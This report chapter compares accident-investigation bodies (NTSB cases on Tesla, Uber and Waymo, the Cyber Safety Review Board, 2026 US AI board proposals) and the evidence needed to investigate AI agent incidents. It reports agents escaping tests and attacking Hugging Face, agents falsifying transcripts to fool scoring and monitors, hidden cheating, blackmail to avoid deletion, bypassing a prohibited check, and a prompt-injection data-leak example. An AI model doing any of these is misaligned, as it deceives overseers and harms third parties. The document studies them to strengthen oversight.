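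On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when a Model X on Autopilot sped up and hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation. Korosec (2018) reports in *Behind Tesla’s War of Words With the Federal Agency* that Tesla said on 27 March it would share no more details until the investigation was over. Three days later Tesla announced that Autopilot had been on, that the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive, and that it had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash.

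Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on 6 April to explain the rules. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. A few days later, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for the crash. Sumwalt called Musk again on 11 April and revoked the company's party status. In the letter confirming this (NTSB, 2018), he called the statement incomplete and analytical, and said it speculated about the cause. Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

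Tesla complained that the NTSB was itself giving the media partial information while barring the company from responding during the 12 to 24 months an investigation takes. A firm whose cars are on the road every day has a legitimate interest in correcting false claims about them. But Tesla went beyond that when it chose facts from a log that nobody else could easily read and used them to blame a dead man whose family was considering a lawsuit.

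The facts Tesla chose for its 2018 statements were a small part of what the log contained, and mainly concerned the driver's part in the crash. Huang had complained that Autopilot kept veering towards the same spot on the road. Claims Journal (2020) reports that data from the car's computer confirmed this had happened four days before the crash, and once more several weeks earlier. The car's collision warning gave no alert and its automatic emergency brakes did not activate, according to FenderBender's *NTSB: Tesla Autosteer 'Completely Inadequate'*. In February 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of its limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on a mobile phone. It also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers poorly.

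Removing Tesla as a party did not stop the investigation or end the company's dealings with the agency. The NTSB could still subpoena records, and it obtained the log data it needed. In his letter, Sumwalt even looked forward to working with Tesla on two other cases where it remained a party, a crash in Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest. The sanction was quite mild, but it was probably as severe as the agency could make it without risking the cooperation it needed from Tesla in those cases.

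Tesla had still not answered the 2017 recommendations. The NTSB asks carmakers to reply within 90 days, and FenderBender reported that Tesla had gone 881 days without replying by the time of the Mountain View meeting. In October 2021 Homendy wrote to Musk that the other five companies had described what they would do but Tesla had never officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. By then Tesla was letting ordinary customers test a more ambitious system on public roads. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* quotes Homendy as writing that Tesla was doing this "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes.

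The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can make a carmaker fix a defect, which the NTSB cannot. Tesla had pointed this out in 2018, when it dismissed the NTSB as an "advisory body". NHTSA sent a written response to the Mountain View recommendations in June 2020, four months after the board's meeting (NHTSA (2020)). The law requires such a response from the transportation department but did not require one from Tesla.

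Tesla eventually changed how it monitors drivers. It began using a camera inside the car in 2021, and in December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million vehicles to add stronger warnings and controls. NHTSA then investigated whether the recall had worked. The NTSB probably deserves some credit, since it had identified the weakness six years before the recall and NHTSA's engineers could read its reports. But Tesla acted when a regulator with power over its sales told it to, and other drivers had died using Autopilot in the meantime.

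### Uber: a party that cooperated

The NTSB had a very different experience with Uber after one of the company's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it hit her.

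The video showed that the operator had been looking down. To learn what the car had been doing, the investigators needed Uber's engineers, who provided the system's data and explained how the software had interpreted it. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched back and forth. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

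The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but took no action for one second. Uber had built in that delay because the system often raised false alarms, and had relied on the operator to brake. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving. An outsider with the raw sensor data might have worked out some of this, but would have struggled to discover the reason for the delay, which was an engineering decision that Uber's staff had to explain.

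The NTSB criticised Uber despite the company's participation in the investigation. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at a mobile phone instead of the road. But it added that Uber had assessed its risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly, and had no proper way to deal with their boredom when the car did most of the driving. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division at the time of the crash. The board also criticised Arizona for weak oversight. Prosecutors, by contrast, decided that Uber had no criminal liability and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

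Uber made changes long before the report came out. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and when it resumed, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB could not repeat it because it had no copy of the system.

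Volvo provided a partial check by simulating how its own braking system would have performed if Uber had left it on. In the simulations, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of the accident and slowed sharply in the other three. Volvo had a reason to make its product look good, and so did Uber with its new software, but the investigators had results from two firms with different interests.

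In its final report, the board recommended that Uber finish building its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. It also asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate each one. At the time, developers could choose whether to publish such an assessment. Uber's cooperation could improve its own practices but could not bind other developers. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

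Uber also had good reasons to cooperate that another developer might not share. Its car had killed a bystander and recorded the event from several angles, and the company wanted permission to test again. It settled quickly with members of Herzberg's family, so it had less to fear from their lawyers. Tesla was subject to the same party rules, but it was selling Autopilot to the public and faced a lawsuit from the Huang family that it did not settle until 2024.

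### Waymo: two open investigations

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was a party to two NTSB investigations in 2026. One concerns its driverless cars repeatedly passing school buses in Austin, Texas, that were loading or unloading children with their red lights flashing. State law requires drivers to stop for these buses. The school district had documented 19 cases by November 2025. That month an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped running cars at the start and end of the school day, as the district had requested, and whether it had a software fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

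Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating its cars in November, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The cars kept passing school buses. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, welcomed it as a chance to offer "transparent insights into our safety-first approach". He added that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

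A case described in the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows why the agency wants the developer to take part in an investigation. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

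Cameras on the bus could capture the car stopping and starting again but not its question to someone in Michigan, so the exchange must have come from Waymo's records. It changes the diagnosis considerably, because it shows that the car had stopped correctly and a person had given it the wrong answer. From the street, the car seemed not to recognise a school bus, which would call for better software. The exchange raises other questions, such as what the worker could see on the screen, how long they had to reply, and why the car accepted an answer that contradicted flashing lights in front of its own cameras. Waymo holds most of the evidence on all of them.

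The district's cameras were valuable because they let a public body count the violations without asking Waymo, and the NTSB made the district a party alongside the company. This check is useful whenever a developer might share its footage selectively, as the robotaxi company Cruise did with regulators after a crash in 2023. Few people affected by a chatbot or a coding agent have their own record of what happened. Hugging Face's server logs may be the closest equivalent in the incidents of 2026, and Hugging Face would have been an obvious second party if a public body had investigated that attack.

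The other investigation concerns a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. She had run into the road from between two parked or waiting vehicles, and she had minor injuries. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. The parties to the investigation are Waymo and the Santa Monica police.

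Five days after the crash, Waymo said that its car had "immediately detected" the child and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that by its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026)). The NTSB can check the car's detection and braking against its log, but the 14 mph estimate depends on assumptions about the hypothetical driver. A careful person outside a school at drop-off time might have been driving slower than the car's initial 17 mph, which would make the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

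The NTSB's preliminary account includes nothing about the human driver or the speed at impact. The agency has kept Waymo as a party, although the company's statement resembled the ones that lost Tesla its party status. Waymo may have published the statement before the NTSB made it a party, and the statement did not blame the child. Even so, once a party has told the public why its product performed well, its engineers will find it harder to tell investigators otherwise.

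The school bus incidents continued after the recall and the first months of the investigation. The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its Austin case (Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 9 November NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

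Waymo answered that it had not received a citation over a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging if it means that its cars no longer pass stopped school buses. But a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo's own logs would be better evidence, because they should include every encounter with a stopped bus, even those that no police officer saw and no camera recorded.

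The NTSB can demand those logs, but it may not publish its conclusions for some time. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the earliest. Waymo had reportedly been planning to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. By the time the board explains what went wrong with the system driving in Austin in January 2026, many of those cars may be running a newer one.

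## Review boards with industry members, and the US proposals for AI

Under the party system, a company's engineers help gather the facts but leave before anyone decides the cause. The US Cyber Safety Review Board let company experts help decide its findings. From 2022 to January 2025, it examined major computer break-ins and software flaws. Its members included employees of Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks, alongside officials from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). In its best-known report, published in April 2024, the board harshly criticized Microsoft. The government dismissed all the members nine months later.

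### How the board worked

President Joe Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers used tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds to enter government networks. The NTSB was the model, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, but the cyber board resembled it only loosely. Congress created the NTSB by statute and its members work full time, whereas the cyber board rested on an executive order and its members, picked by the secretary of homeland security, kept their ordinary jobs. One of the two leaders had to come from government and the other from industry, so Rob Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) became chair and Heather Adkins of Google became deputy.

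The board had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse its requests for documents and interviews. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act.

The executive branch also chose the cases. The secretary was supposed to convene the board after any cyber incident serious enough for the government to set up an emergency coordinating group, and could convene it at other times. Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack. It began instead with a flaw in Log4j, free software built into a vast number of products, and then reviewed Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. Both reports gave sensible advice, but neither required the members to judge a powerful American company.

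### The Microsoft report

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft used to certify the digital passes showing that a user has logged in, so they could forge a pass and open an account without its password.

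DHS announced in August 2023 that the board would review the attack. Microsoft gave the board information and interviews, and described its own unfinished investigation, including 46 theories about what had happened. DHS later said the company had cooperated fully. The board also questioned victims, independent researchers and other cloud companies.

The board learned that the key dated from 2016 and should have been retired years earlier. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused an outage, and had not yet automated the process. A separate flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to open business and government ones. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. The board concluded that the attack "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

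The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of the cause. In September 2023 the company had published a post saying that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed. Microsoft told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, because it had found no such file containing the key. But it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the board, by its own account, had asked repeatedly when it would do so. Without questions from outside the company, the public might have waited much longer for the correction.

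Even so, neither the board nor Microsoft ever established how the hackers got the key. A subpoena might not have helped, because the company seems not to have kept the logs that would have shown how.

The board made 25 recommendations. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. He said that 16 of the recommendations applied to Microsoft and that it was acting on all of them. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and that September it reported that it had begun storing signing keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them automatically. These two changes to how it handled keys address the failure the board had found. Microsoft had launched its security programme in November 2023, five months before the report came out, so the board cannot take all the credit. The board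 had no right to inspect the work, so the public had to rely on Microsoft's description of it.

Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the board's design. The US government was a major customer, its officials were among the victims, and the State Department held logs of the attack. A company with fewer federal contracts, whose hacked customers had kept no logs, could have given the board much less.

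### Competitors as judges

Google competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, so Adkins recused herself from the case. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a policy institute, stood in as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but had left in 2020. The substitution shows how hard it is to find people who understand a large technology company and have never worked for one of its rivals.

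Nothing in the report suggests that rivalry shaped the findings. Microsoft supplied the main facts about the key and did not dispute them. But a company that wanted to dispute such a report could easily argue that rivalry had shaped it, and a board that needs voluntary cooperation has to worry about that. Recusal also deprives the board of expertise, because the people who step aside are often those who know most about the kind of system under review.

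Defenders of industry members argue that only practitioners know enough to do the work. The Microsoft case gives this some support. The board's most damaging evidence was a comparison with other cloud companies, which had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, and people who have run such services know to ask for that comparison. However, the other companies provided the details as witnesses, and a full-time investigator with a few experienced engineers could have asked them the same questions without giving their employees seats on the board.

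Part-time membership seems to have limited the number of cases the board could take more than the speed of its work. The Microsoft review took about seven months, less than most NTSB investigations, but the board finished only three reviews in total. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), whose subtitle includes the phrase "enduring questions", is the record of a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held in January 2024, while the Microsoft review was under way.

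An AI board built this way would have worse conflicts of interest. Few companies develop the most capable models, and three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed by September 2026 that their models had reached beyond their test environments. If a board with members from all three examined the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's member would step aside, and the other two would be judging a failure much like their own employers'. They might be harsh to hurt a competitor, or lenient because a finding that OpenAI should have stopped its tests in June would set a standard that their own companies might not meet. Ordinary recusal rules are written to prevent bias against competitors and do little about this kind of leniency.

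The claim that only insiders have the necessary knowledge is also weaker for AI than it sounds. The outsiders OpenAI invited came from nonprofits, and their main obstacles were limited access and time, which giving another developer a seat would not have fixed.

### Ended by a memo

In late 2024 the board began investigating how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, but it never finished. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees. His memo did not mention the board by name, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The outgoing members were told they could reapply, according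 to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had worked with two other DHS committees, called the dismissals dangerous and purely political, and predicted that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The memo covered every committee, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop the telecoms inquiry in particular, but it stopped the inquiry all the same. The Chemical Safety Board has outlasted Trump's attempts to close it because it has a statute and a budget from Congress, neither of which the cyber board had.

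### Investigating a failure and writing the rules

The American proposals of 2026 use the word "board" for bodies that would do different jobs. An investigating board works out why a particular incident happened. A standards board decides what companies should do in general, such as how to test a model before release. Company experts can be useful on a standards board, where many firms are affected by the result and can argue about what is practical. On an investigating board, they would be deciding whether a named competitor had failed. Giving both jobs to one body is also risky, because it might then have to criticise its own standards.

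Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September, would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint the members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault. The design Johnson describes is much closer to the Chemical Safety Board than to the cyber board, and it reserves no seats for industry.

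Markey's board could therefore end up with empty seats, as the Chemical Safety Board has. The limit on party membership might make the board harder for one president to control, but it would not require a president to nominate anyone.

The bill's trigger may cause more trouble. The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, much as Transocean disputed the words "stationary source". An attack that OpenAI confirmed in September would be even harder to fit, because the victim was the Australian government rather than the American one. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the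 breach in August, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company told him only on 10 September, by writing to a general government inbox.

Break-ins are far too common for a small board to investigate them all, so some limit is necessary. The lawyer Paul Rosenzweig argued in 2018 that a computer safety board would need a threshold for review, according to R Street's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?*. He also wanted the board to accept that no defence is perfect and that attackers are hard to identify. Identifying the attacker was less difficult than usual in the 2026 incidents, because the developers had records of what their own agents had done. A threshold for AI could depend on how much control the developer had lost as well as on who owned the affected computers.

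In November a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bill came amid a series of technology outages and that lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Bipartisan support would help the new board avoid the problem that ended the first cyber board, because an administration cannot abolish a board by memo if Congress created it by statute. That support would not by itself make the board independent of industry. The first board depended on companies for evidence even though officials held half its seats.

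### A board for standards

Senator Mark Warner was an early supporter of NTSB-style panels for cyberattacks. His AI bill of July 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would instead set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. The commerce and treasury secretaries and the heads of NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would also add experts from outside government, some who work with AI developers and some who do not.

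This board would decide which abilities make a model a serious risk and write best practices, for instance on security and the danger from a company's own staff. It would not investigate accidents. Under the bill, companies, researchers and others could voluntarily report incidents to a separate database, but nobody would have a duty to find out why an incident happened.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than in many advisory bodies. Members would have to disclose their jobs and financial interests publicly, and the board would remove anyone who broke the policy. Members could not take part in decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". That wording suits a vote on a contract, but it is less clear whether it would stop a developer's employee from voting on a testing standard that the developer already meets and a smaller rival does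 not.

The bill does include one strong power over developers, who would have to give the NSA access to a new frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. A developer that did not would have a week to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. But the duty applies to models that a company is about to put on the market, so it would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

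On 29 September Warner tried to advance another bill, for an AI Safety Board, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. Cruz was already working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Earlier that month, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that its sources considered the Cruz bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Warner's bill had poor prospects, whatever its merits, because the majority leader backed a different one.

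### The White House accord

The same day, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a two-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. A company that develops frontier models should have:

- internal controls on what its models can do, which should also stop them hacking systems in unintended ways
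- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of its board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors". This wording seems to leave them free to choose and pay their own. Companies commonly choose and pay their financial auditors too, but American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a federal board inspects the audit firms. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

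An auditor who visits regularly could prevent some incidents, and a competent one might have noticed that the test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic were not properly closed. But an audit checks whether controls work in general. After an accident, investigators have to reconstruct a particular week, including what the staff knew and why they carried on. Mascellino's summary mentions no requirement for a company to let its auditor do this or to publish the result. OpenAI already had the fourth layer, a Safety and Security Committee, when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

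Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called for mandatory, independent audits but not for a body to investigate accidents. Mandatory audits would fix the accord's most obvious weakness, but no one would be responsible for finding out what caused an accident.

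| | Who appoints | What starts a review | Can it compel evidence? | Role of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Homeland security secretary | A serious cyber incident, or a request from the secretary or president | No | Employees sat as members |
| Markey's bill | President, with Senate confirmation | An attack by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, or a near miss | Yes, by subpoena | Witnesses |
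| Warner's July bill | Heads of five agencies and departments | Nothing; it sets standards | Developers must give the NSA access before release | Some members may come from developers |
| White House accord | Apparently the companies | Nothing; auditors check controls | No | They run the controls and receive the audits |

Trump also said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not suggest any members. If the president created it by executive order, the next president could end it as easily as Trump's administration ended the cyber board.

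By early December none of the bills had become law. At a House hearing on AI-driven hacks on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they planned to investigate AI companies and push for new regulation, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A congressional committee can subpoena a company without waiting for a new board to be set up and staffed. But its members are politicians who face elections, and they can drop an inquiry as soon as attention moves elsewhere.

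## Getting the evidence, and protecting those who give it

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs of the Hugging Face attack. They had no subpoena, and OpenAI replied three weeks later by pointing to material that it and others had already published. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the logs were still missing. He also noted that OpenAI's report and the outsiders' report describe the agents' instructions and scoring without printing them. Anthropic had received a similar request and, according to Casar's office, also gave an incomplete answer. A committee with a subpoena could have insisted, but its staff would have needed to know which records to ask for, and it could not have recovered any that a company had already deleted.

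### What investigators need to see

An AI agent leaves most of its traces on the developer's computers, unlike a derailed train, whose broken parts lie beside the track. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face could count about 17,600 automated actions by the intruder over two and a half days from its own systems, but could not tell who had sent the intruder or why.

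*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors from its task, tools and surroundings, and cognitive errors from its own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and sends a user's private data to a stranger. An investigator could blame the page, the software that should have filtered out the instruction, or the agent that obeyed it. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair, perhaps by a different company, and the investigator cannot choose between them without seeing the page, the software and the agent's reasoning. Existing public databases of AI incidents seldom include this evidence, because companies report to them voluntarily.

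METR published its own list on 28 July 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Its title in METR's *Updates* is *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

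| Evidence | What it can answer | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What did the agent do, and what did it write beforehand? | The order of events and the first clues to a motive |
| System logs | Did those commands really run? What did monitors flag, and when? | A way to catch a false transcript |
| The exact model version | Would it do the same again, and in what conditions? | Any test of an explanation by experiment |
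| Surrounding software and tools | What could the agent see and reach? | The difference between a bad decision and a broken tool |
| Training data and records | Where did the behaviour come from? | A basis for saying whether the next model will share it |
| Staff testimony | Who knew of the danger, and why did they carry on? | Causes that lie in management |

Investigators need system logs as well as transcripts because agents can tamper with a transcript. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that agents in the Hugging Face case developed a way to make a transcript show one command while running another. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached the answer. An investigator could detect this tampering by comparing the transcript with a separate record of network traffic, but only if the agents could not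 edit that record too. In October METR argued that developers should protect such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead even when nobody has altered it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment showing that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Investigators therefore need to know how the developer trained a model before they decide how much to trust its written reasoning.

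Investigators can learn little about what was running from the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had begun to flatter its users. Even with all the evidence, OpenAI could only suspect that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. A month later xAI's chatbot Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, because somebody had modified its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An investigator who received the model without the modified prompt would have found nothing wrong with it.

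The surrounding software can mislead an agent in more ordinary ways. If the program that passes information to a coding agent cuts off some of the error messages, the agent may leave a bug in place and look careless to anyone who reads only the transcript.

Training data is the hardest evidence to use, because there is so much of it. METR proposes running automated classifiers over it to count how often a model did something similar to the incident during training. For a deeper inquiry, investigators could retrain the model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining one of the largest models would be very expensive, so they would probably have to use a smaller one, which would provide weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour in the original.

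Some causes do not appear in any of these records. According to *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that relays this account. If the account is accurate, it explains more about why the tests continued than anything the agents wrote. OpenAI's August reply to Congress did not mention the warnings.

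### Running the accident again

When a wheel bearing burns through, engineers can only test similar bearings. With an AI model, they can test the same one again if the developer has kept it. They restart it from the point just before the harmful act, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Because a model's answers vary, they do this many times and count how often the act recurs. Then they change one detail and count again. If the act becomes much rarer, that detail probably helped to cause it.

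*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay that accompanies a 2026 research paper, calls this kind of work model forensics. It is meant to distinguish misalignment, where a system knowingly went against the user's wishes, from a mistake, where it did harm without realising. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused, a simple filter that requires a person to approve deletions should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

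The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a fictional scenario where it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%. They had to rerun the scenario to measure this, because transcripts alone would not have shown it.

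In another example, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a piece of software and save the change. Errors already in the software blocked the save, so the model had to either fix them all or bypass the check, which its instructions prohibited. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often writing that the repairs would be a lot of work.

The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort. As they reduced the number of errors, it evaded the check less often, which fits that explanation. They also asked the model what somebody else in that position ought to do. It never answered that the errors should stay, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. Finally, they let it choose how widely a reviewer would examine its work. If it were trying to hide something, it should have chosen a narrow review after cheating, but it did not. The researchers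 concluded that Kimi really was avoiding effort, and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also admit that the model may have recognised that the last choice was a test.

This last difficulty affects the whole method. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may play along because it thinks the situation is a game. Different motives can also produce the same act, so a rerun can rule out an explanation more easily than it can prove one.

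Investigations can also fail for the more mundane reason that records are missing. At a minimum, investigators need the full message history and a copy of the files the agent was working with. Even then, if the agent used the live internet, the websites it visited will have changed. Another language model can imitate the original websites, but the investigators are then studying the agent in a partly invented environment. A large group of agents is even harder to recreate. In the Hugging Face attack, a small difference in one agent's message could have changed what hundreds of others did next. An investigator could rerun a single agent from its saved messages, but would be unlikely to reproduce what the whole group did over the week.

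If a model does something once in every thousand runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it could easily have seen rare behaviour that a visiting team with a few days and a limited budget would miss.

Developers can also replay an incident to test a remedy. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in late October that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is useful, but the engineers presumably knew by then what the attack looked like. A fairer trial would use incidents they had not seen, chosen by somebody else. Somebody else would also choose the reruns meant to explain a cause, because a developer facing lawsuits has a reason to prefer some explanations to others.

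### Orders, secrets and locked rooms

The most urgent legal step is to stop the developer from deleting evidence. Under the US Stored Communications Act, officials can require an online service to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and for another 90 if they ask again. Congress wrote that rule with customers' emails and files in mind, so it may not cover a company's own test logs, let alone a model.

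Courts can order more. In May 2025 a judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until that September. OpenAI objected that this overrode the wishes of users who had erased their chats. The objection had some merit, since few of those users had anything to do with the case. An order after an AI incident could be much narrower and name the models, dates and test runs. It would also have to explicitly include the model itself and the software around it, because a company could obey an order to keep "records" while it retrained the model that caused the harm.

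A subpoena works for documents that already exist and that investigators can describe. It is slow when a company is determined to resist, as the Chemical Safety Board found with Transocean, and it does not oblige engineers to rerun a model. A company can also comply by delivering far more than anyone can read. A small agency could do little with a copy of all the transcripts that Anthropic checked for its own inquiry unless it had the software and computing power to search them.

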